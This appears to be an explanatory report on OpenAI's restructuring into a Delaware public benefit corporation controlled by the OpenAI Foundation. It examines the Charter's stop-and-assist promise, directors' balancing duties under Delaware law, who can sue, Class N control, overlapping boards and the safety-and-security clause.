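The Foundation's certificate is easier to amend than its rank would lead you to expect. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, only the directors could vote on amendments, because they were the nonprofit's only members. Those bylaws allowed at most seven directors and the board is now larger, so OpenAI has changed them since, but a charity has no stockholders and few other people who could vote.

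The California agreement only partly closes this gap. OpenAI promised that the mission in the certificate would remain the Foundation's mission "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the mission at the closing of the deal but not clearly afterwards. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in OpenAI Group's mission, but this rule doesn't expressly cover a change in the Foundation's own purpose.

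The missions of the two entities must be identical, so a new purpose for the Foundation would require a new one for OpenAI Group, which would trigger the notice. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. These provisions would make it difficult for OpenAI to rewrite the binding mission as quietly as it rewrote the one on its tax form.

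OpenAI Group can't amend any part of Article III without the Foundation's prior written approval for as long as the Foundation holds its special Class N stock. Nearly the same people would be asking for the approval and giving it, which weakens an otherwise strong protection, so the notice to the attorney general may be the more useful check. Nobody had tested these rules by the autumn of 2026. Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and no amendment to OpenAI Group's certificate.

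### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter is the hardest text to classify, because it contains OpenAI's most demanding safety promise. It sets out "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", one of which deals with a race to build AGI that leaves no time for "adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. People usually call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

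The promise follows from the mission. If the aim is for AGI to benefit everyone, it doesn't matter who builds it, and a reckless race between two careful developers could make things worse. OpenAI accepted this in the Charter, writing that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". The promise is very unusual for a business with stockholders, because it might require the company to give up the most valuable product in its history and help a rival sell it.

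Before the restructuring, investors and employees signed agreements that gave the Charter contractual force. OpenAI (2023) included the word "safe" in its statement of the mission in a company agreement for one of its for-profit entities. The restructuring replaced the old for-profit company with a corporation whose certificate does not include the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment.

The two attorneys general brought the Charter back in a weaker form. Under paragraph 4 of the California agreement, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's announcement goes a little further by listing "using the principles" among OpenAI's commitments. According to Not for Private Gain, a lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The group agreed that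 the concession was important, but wrote that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in OpenAI Group's certificate to bind the company legally.

If the promise were in the certificate, it would bind OpenAI Group's directors directly, and people who bought the stock would be accepting those terms. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to remove it. As things stand, the directors can treat the promise as one consideration among several. When they decide whether to help a rival, they have to weigh the interests of the stockholders, who would stand to lose a great deal of money. If the decision counted as a safety issue, however, the directors could consider only the mission. There is a good argument that it should count, since OpenAI made the promise for the sake of safety, but OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets the clause.

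Publication of the Charter gives the attorneys general some basis for enforcing it. If OpenAI took the Charter down, it would plainly break the California agreement. If it left the page up but ignored the promise, California could argue that OpenAI Group was no longer using the principles it had said it would use, and Delaware could make the same argument based on firmer wording. Either state would face obstacles. The California agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so California would have to hold the Foundation responsible for what OpenAI Group did. The agreement also identifies the Charter by its web address, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could comply by publishing a revised version. And the promise applies only to a rival that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so OpenAI could say that no such rival exists.

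The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, including the promise. Not for Private Gain noted that OpenAI had given little sign of how it now regards the commitment, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report on the mission what it had done to prepare. The question had become practical by then because Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI, at least internally, by the end of the year.

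## What does Delaware law require of a public benefit corporation?

Outside safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the stated public benefit, like the directors of any other Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each must get. It protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. As long as OpenAI Group's shares are unlisted, the stockholders who sue must together own at least $10 billion of its stock.

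The rules are in eight short sections of Delaware's General Corporation Law, numbered 361 to 368 and titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of Delaware corporate law still applies wherever these sections don't change it. For example, a director who made OpenAI Group overpay for a business that the director secretly owned would face the same liability as a director of any other Delaware corporation.

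### The stated benefit

Under section 362, a public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and it is meant to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". A public benefit is a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on some category of people, organisations, communities or interests. Effects on stockholders as stockholders don't count, so a company can't name a rising share price as its benefit.

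OpenAI Group's mission easily meets this test, but it is about as broad as a benefit can be, which makes failure hard to prove. If a company's stated benefit is teaching children to read, a stockholder can find out how many children learned. There is no similar way to check whether AGI benefits all of humanity, especially before AGI exists, and a board can present almost any product launch as progress towards that goal.

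Two minor sections also affect OpenAI. Section 364 requires stock certificates to state conspicuously that the company is a public benefit corporation, so investors can't easily claim they weren't told. Section 363 bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI Group can't absorb the Foundation through a merger.

### How the duty differs from an ordinary company's

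Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation ultimately work for its stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, cite two cases for this rule. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder with shares in many other companies complained that Meta pursued its own profits at the expense of the wider economy. The stockholder lost because directors must seek to maximise the long-term value of their own corporation. Under *In re Trados* (2013), directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally". For example, a board may treat workers well to make the company more valuable, but not as an end in itself.

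The rule is strictest when a board sells control of the company. Since *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors in that position have had to get the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

In everyday business, ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations are more alike than their legal duties suggest. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess informed directors who act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. The board of an ordinary AI company could therefore delay a model for more safety testing if it believed the delay would help the company in the long run, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits or a scandal. But if directors think that protecting the public will cost stockholders money even in the long run, only the board of a public benefit corporation can openly choose to do so.

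Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the company's mission and commercial success but does not rank them, so the board decides how much each interest counts, as Ebrahim rightly says. This duty matters most when the two conflict. Nothing in the statute ensures that they will align, although OpenAI's structure page describes the form as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together".

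### What protects the directors

Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone "on account of" that person's interest in the public benefit, or to people whose only connection to the company is that its conduct affects them. OpenAI Group's stated benefit is for all of humanity, so nearly everyone on earth is a beneficiary to whom its directors owe no duty. They must take the public's interests into account, but they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders. The Foundation's directors do owe duties to the public, and people who don't own stock have tried other legal routes to sue.

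The same subsection protects directors against stockholders' claims through what lawyers call a safe harbour. Directors are treated as having met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision meets the last condition if at least one sensible person would approve it.

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A director with a large stake in OpenAI could therefore weigh growth against the mission and still count as disinterested. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance is also neither bad faith nor disloyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for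 disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. At a company with the usual clause excusing directors, those who lost a balancing case would probably pay nothing. Stockholders could realistically hope for, at most, a court order stopping or reversing the decision.

### The first court decision

A court first ruled on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided the case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes.

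MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running short of cash in early 2025, and its loan agreements required a minimum balance by 31 January. Two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and about 25.5 percent of its stock, according to the law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). They first offered $15 million. One day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their debt into stock.

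In the final deal, the lenders lent roughly $28 million and could raise their stake to nearly 85 percent, cutting the other stockholders' combined stake from 74.5 percent to 15 percent. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, well below the price in the company's 2021 fundraising, Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. Three directors with no ties to the lenders hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, told the adviser to look for alternatives, and then approved the deal. The stockholders never voted on it, and some sued, arguing that under *Revlon* the three directors should have searched harder for a better offer.

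Cook dismissed the case. He reasoned that a duty to get the best price can't apply to the directors of a public benefit corporation because it would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still examine a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside a "range of reasonableness". He didn't need to decide, because the safe harbour already protected the directors.

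To defeat the safe harbour, stockholders must allege specific facts showing that the directors failed one of its conditions. These stockholders conceded that the three directors had no conflict, and alleged only that they were badly informed about the price. Cook held that even under the closer form of review, the stockholders had to show a failure to become informed about all three interests. Morrison Foerster found that the complaint used the words "public benefit" just once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The stockholders later argued that no balancing had taken place, but Cook rejected the argument as too late and too vague. He read the sensible-person condition as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing, and MPower had received money it badly needed.

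The requirement to show a failure on all three interests could make a mission harder to enforce. If OpenAI Group's board studied a decision's effect on the share price in great detail but never discussed the mission, Cook's reasoning, taken literally, would defeat a stockholder's complaint, because the board had informed itself about one of the three interests. Morrison Foerster noticed the same implication but advised directors not to rely on it. It would be strange if a board could meet a duty to balance three interests by looking at only one, so a later court might well confine the point to complaints like the one in that case, which ignored the balancing duty altogether.

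The decision is also a limited precedent, because it comes from a trial court and Cook did not dismiss the case on the basis of his remarks about *Revlon*. He also wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under another safe harbour, which Delaware amended in 2025 and which covers ordinary corporations too, according to Greco and Guarnera. So the directors of an ordinary company might have won on the same facts.

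In a May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote that no one had ever tried to enforce a public benefit in a reported case. No one tried to in *Drakes Landing* either, where the stockholders wanted a better price.

### The report that Delaware doesn't require

Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside body to check the results, unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

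Delaware law requires less than many people believe. It does not require an annual public report, though Ebrahim, for instance, wrote that a public benefit corporation "must issue an annual benefit report" to its shareholders and the public. The mistake probably comes from other states, many of which require such a report from similar companies.

OpenAI Group has to publish an annual report only because OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress towards the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice did not list such a report when it announced OpenAI's commitments to Delaware.

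The source of a reporting duty affects who can complain if a report is late or empty. The statement under section 366 is for stockholders, while the annual report comes from a promise to California's attorney general. That promise is less secure than a statutory duty, because the public would lose the annual report if OpenAI and California ended their agreement. Stockholders would still get their statement every two years.

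### Who can sue over the balance

Section 367 limits suits over the balancing duty to stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

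This table uses the $500 billion valuation implied by the October 2025 restructuring and the $852 billion valuation CBS News reported in June 2026.

| OpenAI Group's value | Stock needed while unlisted | Stock needed once listed | Listed threshold as a share of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million | 0.0004% |
| $852 billion | About $17 billion | $2 million | About 0.0002% |

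The Foundation and Microsoft, with about 26 and 27 percent of the stock in 2025, could each meet the 2 percent threshold to sue alone. The Foundation is unlikely to sue a board made up mostly of its own directors. At the 2025 valuation, an employee with $50 million in shares would need 199 colleagues with as much to reach the threshold.

At that valuation, a stock market listing would reduce the stake needed to sue by a factor of 5,000, to $2 million. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could then sue together, as could a charity that bought enough shares for the purpose. The lower threshold would apply only after the listing, so OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026 did not trigger it. In September, Not for Private Gain noted reports that OpenAI planned to go public in 2027 or sooner.

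The new plaintiffs could include investors who thought the board was spending too much on the public, since the same low threshold would apply to them. Critics who bought stock only after a decision they disliked would face a further obstacle if they sued on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, because Delaware generally requires such plaintiffs to have owned stock at the time of the decision. An older version of section 367, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, which left some room to argue that the threshold did not apply to stockholders who sued directly. The current text covers every type of action.

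A listing would not make these cases easier to win either, because the safe harbour is the same for listed and unlisted companies. Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations are listed or plan to be, according to the law firm Weil, and there is still very little case law on their directors' duties. Anyone who sued OpenAI Group would need evidence of what its board had discussed. The law firm Akerman advises boards to record in the minutes how they balance competing interests, and notes that Cook repeatedly mentioned the MPower stockholders' failure to obtain the company's books and records.

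### Is the directors' freedom a weakness?

In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain called the duty to the public benefit "toothless in practice" because only large stockholders could enforce it. The signatories, including Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations, doubted that the Foundation's power to fire directors would help. If directors concluded that the balancing duty required them to put profit first and the Foundation fired them, their replacements would face the same facts and might have to make the same choice.

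Many corporate lawyers regard the same freedom as the point of the form. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Morrison Foerster reports that some practitioners call the form a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile takeovers. If OpenAI Group's board decided to sell the company and the highest bidder planned to abandon the mission, the directors could accept a lower price from a buyer who would keep it, or call off the sale. An ordinary corporation's board would have to take the best price in that situation.

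*Drakes Landing* undermines the letter's claim that the balancing duty might force directors to put profit first. If directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court would almost certainly protect their decision to put the mission first, even if it was expensive. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, reads the ruling as confirming that directors "can and must balance". But the ruling strengthens the letter's main complaint, that nobody can make directors put the mission first. The court made it hard for stockholders to challenge a decision, and it would be just as hard for those who thought the board had sacrificed the public interest.

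The law therefore protects a board that wants to put the public first but does very little to make an unwilling board do so. OpenAI Group also faces commercial pressure to favor profit, because it has to keep raising money from investors who want a return and many of its employees hold stock. Its directors can lawfully resist that pressure, but whether they will depends a good deal on who can appoint and remove them.

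## Who owns OpenAI Group, and who controls it?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, although it owned only 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed and probably owns less now. Its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N stock, and doesn't depend on how much ordinary stock it has. Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the company but can't choose its board. The Foundation's control is weaker in practice because nearly all the people who exercise it are also directors of OpenAI Group.

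### The owners

At the closing, Microsoft's 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, according to The Decoder. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and under the old structure it reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of OpenAI's profits.

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) values the Foundation's stake after that round at $221.5 billion if the Foundation still owned 26 percent, and at about $190 billion if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole $122 billion. The lower value is 26 percent of the $730 billion the company was worth before the new money arrived. It is more likely, because a company normally raises money for itself by selling new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing holders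 own.

The table applies the same calculation to the other owners. It treats all the stock sold in March as new and puts it in its own row, whoever bought it.

| Owner | Stake at closing | Value at closing | Stake after March 2026 | Value after March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.1% | $197 billion |
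| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers in the March round | – | – | 14.3% | $122 billion |

Published values for the Foundation's stake will keep differing for the same reason. In September 2026, *Not For Private Gain* rounded the stake's value to "close to $200 billion". A much higher figure either uses a newer valuation of the company or doesn't adjust the original 26 percent for shares sold since.

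The Foundation's stake could shrink further. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly suggested that several AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their stock. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not said whose shares it would use. If they all came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to about 17 percent and OpenAI Group's other investors would give up no shares.

### What replaced the profit caps

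Now that the profit caps are gone, the Foundation shares in profits in proportion to its stock, like any other shareholder. In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain compared this with the nonprofit's previous claim to about 2 percent of the equity (according to 2023 press reports) and all profits above the caps.

This exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it does extraordinarily well. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the final caps, so this example uses an invented figure. It assumes the caps took effect once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, and it ignores any later sales of stock. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old structure, but would receive $260 billion with its 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.02 trillion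 under the old structure, but would receive $1.3 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either structure if OpenAI paid out about $1.32 trillion.

So whether the Foundation got a fair price depends mostly on how likely one thinks the enormous outcomes are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thinks those outcomes made up most of the company's expected value. He puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and says there is a plausible case for over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he argued before the deal closed that a fair price would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Still, the 26 percent is well above the $30 billion stake the press reported in January 2025, which would have been between 9 and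 19 percent.

The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) argues that profit caps are frequently ineffective or easy to get around, especially when investors have strategic aims or can benefit indirectly. Microsoft is a fairly clear example, since a cap on its returns from OpenAI would not have limited what it earned by putting OpenAI's models into its own products. This is a good reason to doubt that the caps restrained OpenAI's commercial behaviour, but a weaker reason to think the nonprofit lost nothing. The caps also gave the nonprofit a right to money, which could have been worth a lot even if the caps changed nobody's conduct.

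The Foundation got some of this upside back through a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. According to OpenAI, the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. Measured from the closing, a tenfold rise requires growth of nearly 17 percent a year until October 2040. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no number, so outsiders can't calculate how much it makes up for the loss of the caps.

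Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this might bias its Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The deadline does encourage speed to some extent, since a tenfold rise in 2042 would earn nothing extra. But as OpenAI describes it, the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed launch that raised the price in 2030 would earn the Foundation nothing from the warrant if a disaster had ruined the company by 2040.

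The warrant is better described as an incentive to take risks. It pays nothing if the share price rises ninefold, and its holder loses nothing on it if the company collapses, so it is worth most to a holder who prefers a gamble to steady growth. The Foundation's ordinary stock gives it a reason to be cautious, because it would lose that value if the company failed.

### How the Foundation's control works

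OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets the company issue up to 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one share beyond 17.87 billion is probably the Class N stock. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a clause that gives the Foundation a majority of the votes for directors as long as it owns one Class N share. Because a majority can fill every seat, the Foundation could sell all its other stock to pay for grants and still choose the whole board.

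The Foundation can remove directors. The other stockholders can too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months (three directors on a board of nine).

Fried and Reiter read the rule as requiring two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own, while Not for Private Gain describes a two-thirds vote of all stockholders. If each share carries one vote, the difference between these readings mattered little at the closing, because the other investors could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft on either one. It may matter more now, because unless Microsoft bought stock in March 2026, it holds only about 30 percent of the shares outside the Foundation. On Fried and Reiter's reading, the other investors could then reach two-thirds without it.

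Fried and Reiter think the stockholders' power to remove directors has "little bite", since the Foundation can immediately fill an empty seat with anyone it likes. Not for Private Gain takes the power more seriously, because stockholders could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Investors can't install their own board this way, but a director who knows that large investors can force a public removal vote may become more careful about annoying them.

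The Foundation also has a veto over certain decisions. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, which quotes the certificate, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III, which contains the mission;
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for one class of common stock, Class B;
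- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These vetoes protect the Foundation's position but give it little say in how the company runs. They don't cover the budget, lobbying, most contracts or the choice of products. If the Foundation dislikes what OpenAI Group does in these areas, it has to replace directors or threaten to, unless the matter concerns safety and its committee can step in. Not for Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit had "management-level control" of the business.

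Fried and Reiter, by contrast, describe the new structure as very similar to the old one, because the same self-appointed group still runs the for-profit company and investors still can't dismiss it. They add that Delaware law may impose fiduciary duties on the Foundation, as controlling stockholder, when it blocks a decision. Those duties would hardly restrain it, since a public benefit corporation doesn't have to put profit first. They worry that investors could suffer if the Foundation pursued its mission too zealously, while Not for Private Gain focuses on the risk to the public. The two accounts mostly agree on the formal powers but differ over whether it matters that the nonprofit's board now has to act through a second board made up of nearly the same people.

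### Did the Foundation give up 74 percent of its control?

Ebrahim's claim that the Foundation lost nearly three-quarters of its control confuses ownership with control. In 2023 the nonprofit controlled the old company completely while reportedly owning about 2 percent of it. If control were proportional to ownership, the restructuring would have increased the nonprofit's control thirteenfold, which is impossible because it already had full control.

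The Foundation lost forms of control that can't be measured as a percentage. It no longer manages the business directly, and it no longer has the special right to govern AGI that Altman described to Congress in 2023.

Class N stock can also protect incumbent directors from outside investors, which has little to do with the mission. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. Not for Private Gain concluded from this that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments chiefly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

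### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's board chooses its own members, so no outside body elects the people who control OpenAI Group. The board had ten directors as of September 2026. The table lists the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain found for each.

| Director | On OpenAI Group's board | Ties to OpenAI or its market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
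| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
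| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, but attends as an observer | None listed |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board later, bringing it to eleven members. OpenAI Report Card counted nine shared directors in both September and October, so Christiano appears to serve only on the Foundation's board.

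If so, the appointment helps OpenAI meet a deadline, since both states required a second Foundation-only director, besides Kolter, within a year of the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the requirement as at least two Foundation directors who don't serve on OpenAI Group's board, so a newcomer would count. The California agreement requires "at least one current NFP director" in addition to Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit, and "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's structure page also said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests an existing director. But California would have little reason to insist on one, since a director who has never served OpenAI Group's stockholders is probably more independent of them than one who has just stopped.

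OpenAI says the overlap helps "avoid fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit, since two boards with different members could end up fighting each other, and a Foundation board with no seats at the company might know too little to supervise it. But the overlap also makes the Foundation's power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors much less of a threat, because most of the people who hold that power are the directors it would be used against. The Foundation's board has eleven members, and the two who don't sit on OpenAI Group's board would need four of the other nine to join them for a majority.

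The directors also owe different duties in their two roles. The California agreement requires annual training on this difference, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Not for Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles apart. Fried and Reiter identify another incentive for the directors to pursue profit, which is that they decide where the Foundation's money goes, and a higher share price gives them more to spend on causes they favour.

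In October 2025, OpenAI adopted bylaws that make it harder for the company's board to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026, analysed them. Drecksler (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* that two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors must now agree to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. OpenAI Group has had eight nonemployee directors since July, so a dismissal would need six votes, and any three directors could block it. The Foundation could still force a dismissal by first replacing the directors who opposed it, but that would take longer and be far more visible than the vote of November 2023.

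Another such vote seems unlikely in any case. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" and says the current board is pressing OpenAI harder for investor returns. Fried and Reiter also expect the current directors to act differently from their predecessors, partly because OpenAI presumably chose them with that in mind.

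### Who counts as independent?

The California agreement requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or a member of management, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent when it announced the new structure.

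If all the ties in the table were disqualifying, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would qualify, three of the nine directors on OpenAI Group's board. The share was higher before Vélez and Vince were appointed, when the same three sat on a board of seven.

That standard is probably too strict. A large bank that buys software from OpenAI has many other suppliers, and its chief executive, as a customer, may want OpenAI's products to be safe and reliable. Taylor and D'Angelo have more at stake because their companies sell services that rely on OpenAI's models, so a decision to delay a model could directly affect those businesses. Altman has the clearest conflict, because he has invested in companies that deal with OpenAI and could gain from the terms it gives them. Transformer reported that he was not taking equity in OpenAI Group, which removes one motive to favour its stockholders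 but leaves the conflict from his other holdings.

OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing its reasons. The California agreement also requires conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of only independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed or of who sat on them. It asked OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

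### Would the Foundation keep control after a public offering?

Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New ordinary shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company, but the Class N stock would preserve its majority of the votes for directors. Public investors already accept similar arrangements at other companies. Fried and Reiter cite the chocolate company Hershey, where a charitable trust holds roughly 80 percent of the votes. They warn that this example should not give OpenAI's investors much comfort, because Hershey's trust needs the company's profits to support a school, while OpenAI's mission may require the company to give up profits.

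For the same reason, investors might ask OpenAI to weaken the Class N stock before they buy. Companies often rewrite their certificates when they go public, and OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval for any change that reduced the Foundation's special rights. The 21 days' notice to California's attorney general would also apply. But nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of OpenAI Group, which would want to sell the shares. The California agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock altogether.

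A stock exchange listing could also change the rules on board independence. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq usually require a majority of directors to be independent, but they exempt "controlled" companies, in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. OpenAI Group would probably qualify for the exemption, and its agreements with the two states would then be the main source of the requirement for a majority-independent board.

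OpenAI had made no public commitment on any of this by September 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the Foundation's powers over directors would survive a public offering. It also asked about the Safety and Security Committee's right to approve safety decisions, which comes from a separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI has not published that contract, so prospective investors and the public can't tell whether the two boards could change it when the company goes public.

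## When must directors ignore stockholders' financial interests?

OpenAI Group's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests and consider only the mission when they decide a safety or security issue. The balancing duty applies to all other decisions. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the company from releasing a model. It is hard to say exactly which decisions count as safety issues rather than ordinary business, partly because OpenAI hasn't published the documents that describe the committee's powers.

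### The safety-and-security clause

According to the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group's certificate requires the board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests and every other interest. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the same rule as covering issues related to OpenAI "and its technology".

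According to the agreement, the clause is consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law. That section puts the board in charge of a corporation, except where the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. OpenAI Group's certificate leaves the directors in charge but limits what they may consider in one class of decisions. State intervention in what a business puts in its certificate "does not happen often", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

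A stockholder might argue that the clause is invalid, because section 365(a) requires the directors of every public benefit corporation to balance three interests and makes no exception for safety. No court has ruled on this. In its May 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain assumed that a certificate could change the directors' default duties. Even if a court accepted the argument, the stockholder would probably gain little, because informed directors with no conflict of interest can give the mission nearly all the weight under the ordinary balancing duty.

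Suppose three more months of testing would cost OpenAI Group $2 billion in sales. The balancing duty would let the directors weigh the lost sales against the danger to the public and lawfully decide either way, but the clause requires them to ignore the lost sales. A director who voted against the delay because stockholders would lose money would violate the certificate.

The clause doesn't require directors to choose the safest option. The mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and a model that is never released benefits nobody. Directors could approve a risky release because they believed it would do much more good than harm.

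Directors can also consider money indirectly. OpenAI has long argued that it needs to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, and staying there is expensive. A director could therefore argue that a delay would damage the mission by weakening OpenAI and giving the lead to a less careful rival. If the director sincerely believes this, the argument seems to comply with the clause, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary concern about the share price. For important decisions such as releasing a model, Not for Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

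The clause simplifies the duties of directors who sit on both boards. On safety, they must put the mission first in both roles, so they can't defend a vote by saying stockholders' interests required it.

The agreement describes a rule for directors, but employees make most safety decisions. For example, they choose which tests to run on an unreleased model and whether to stop a test when something looks wrong. Few of these choices would reach a board meeting, so a board that took the clause seriously would presumably tell its managers to follow the same rule.

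### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body in May 2024. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman led it and that it made recommendations to the full board. So Altman, the chief executive, was helping to lead the group that reviewed his own company's safety.

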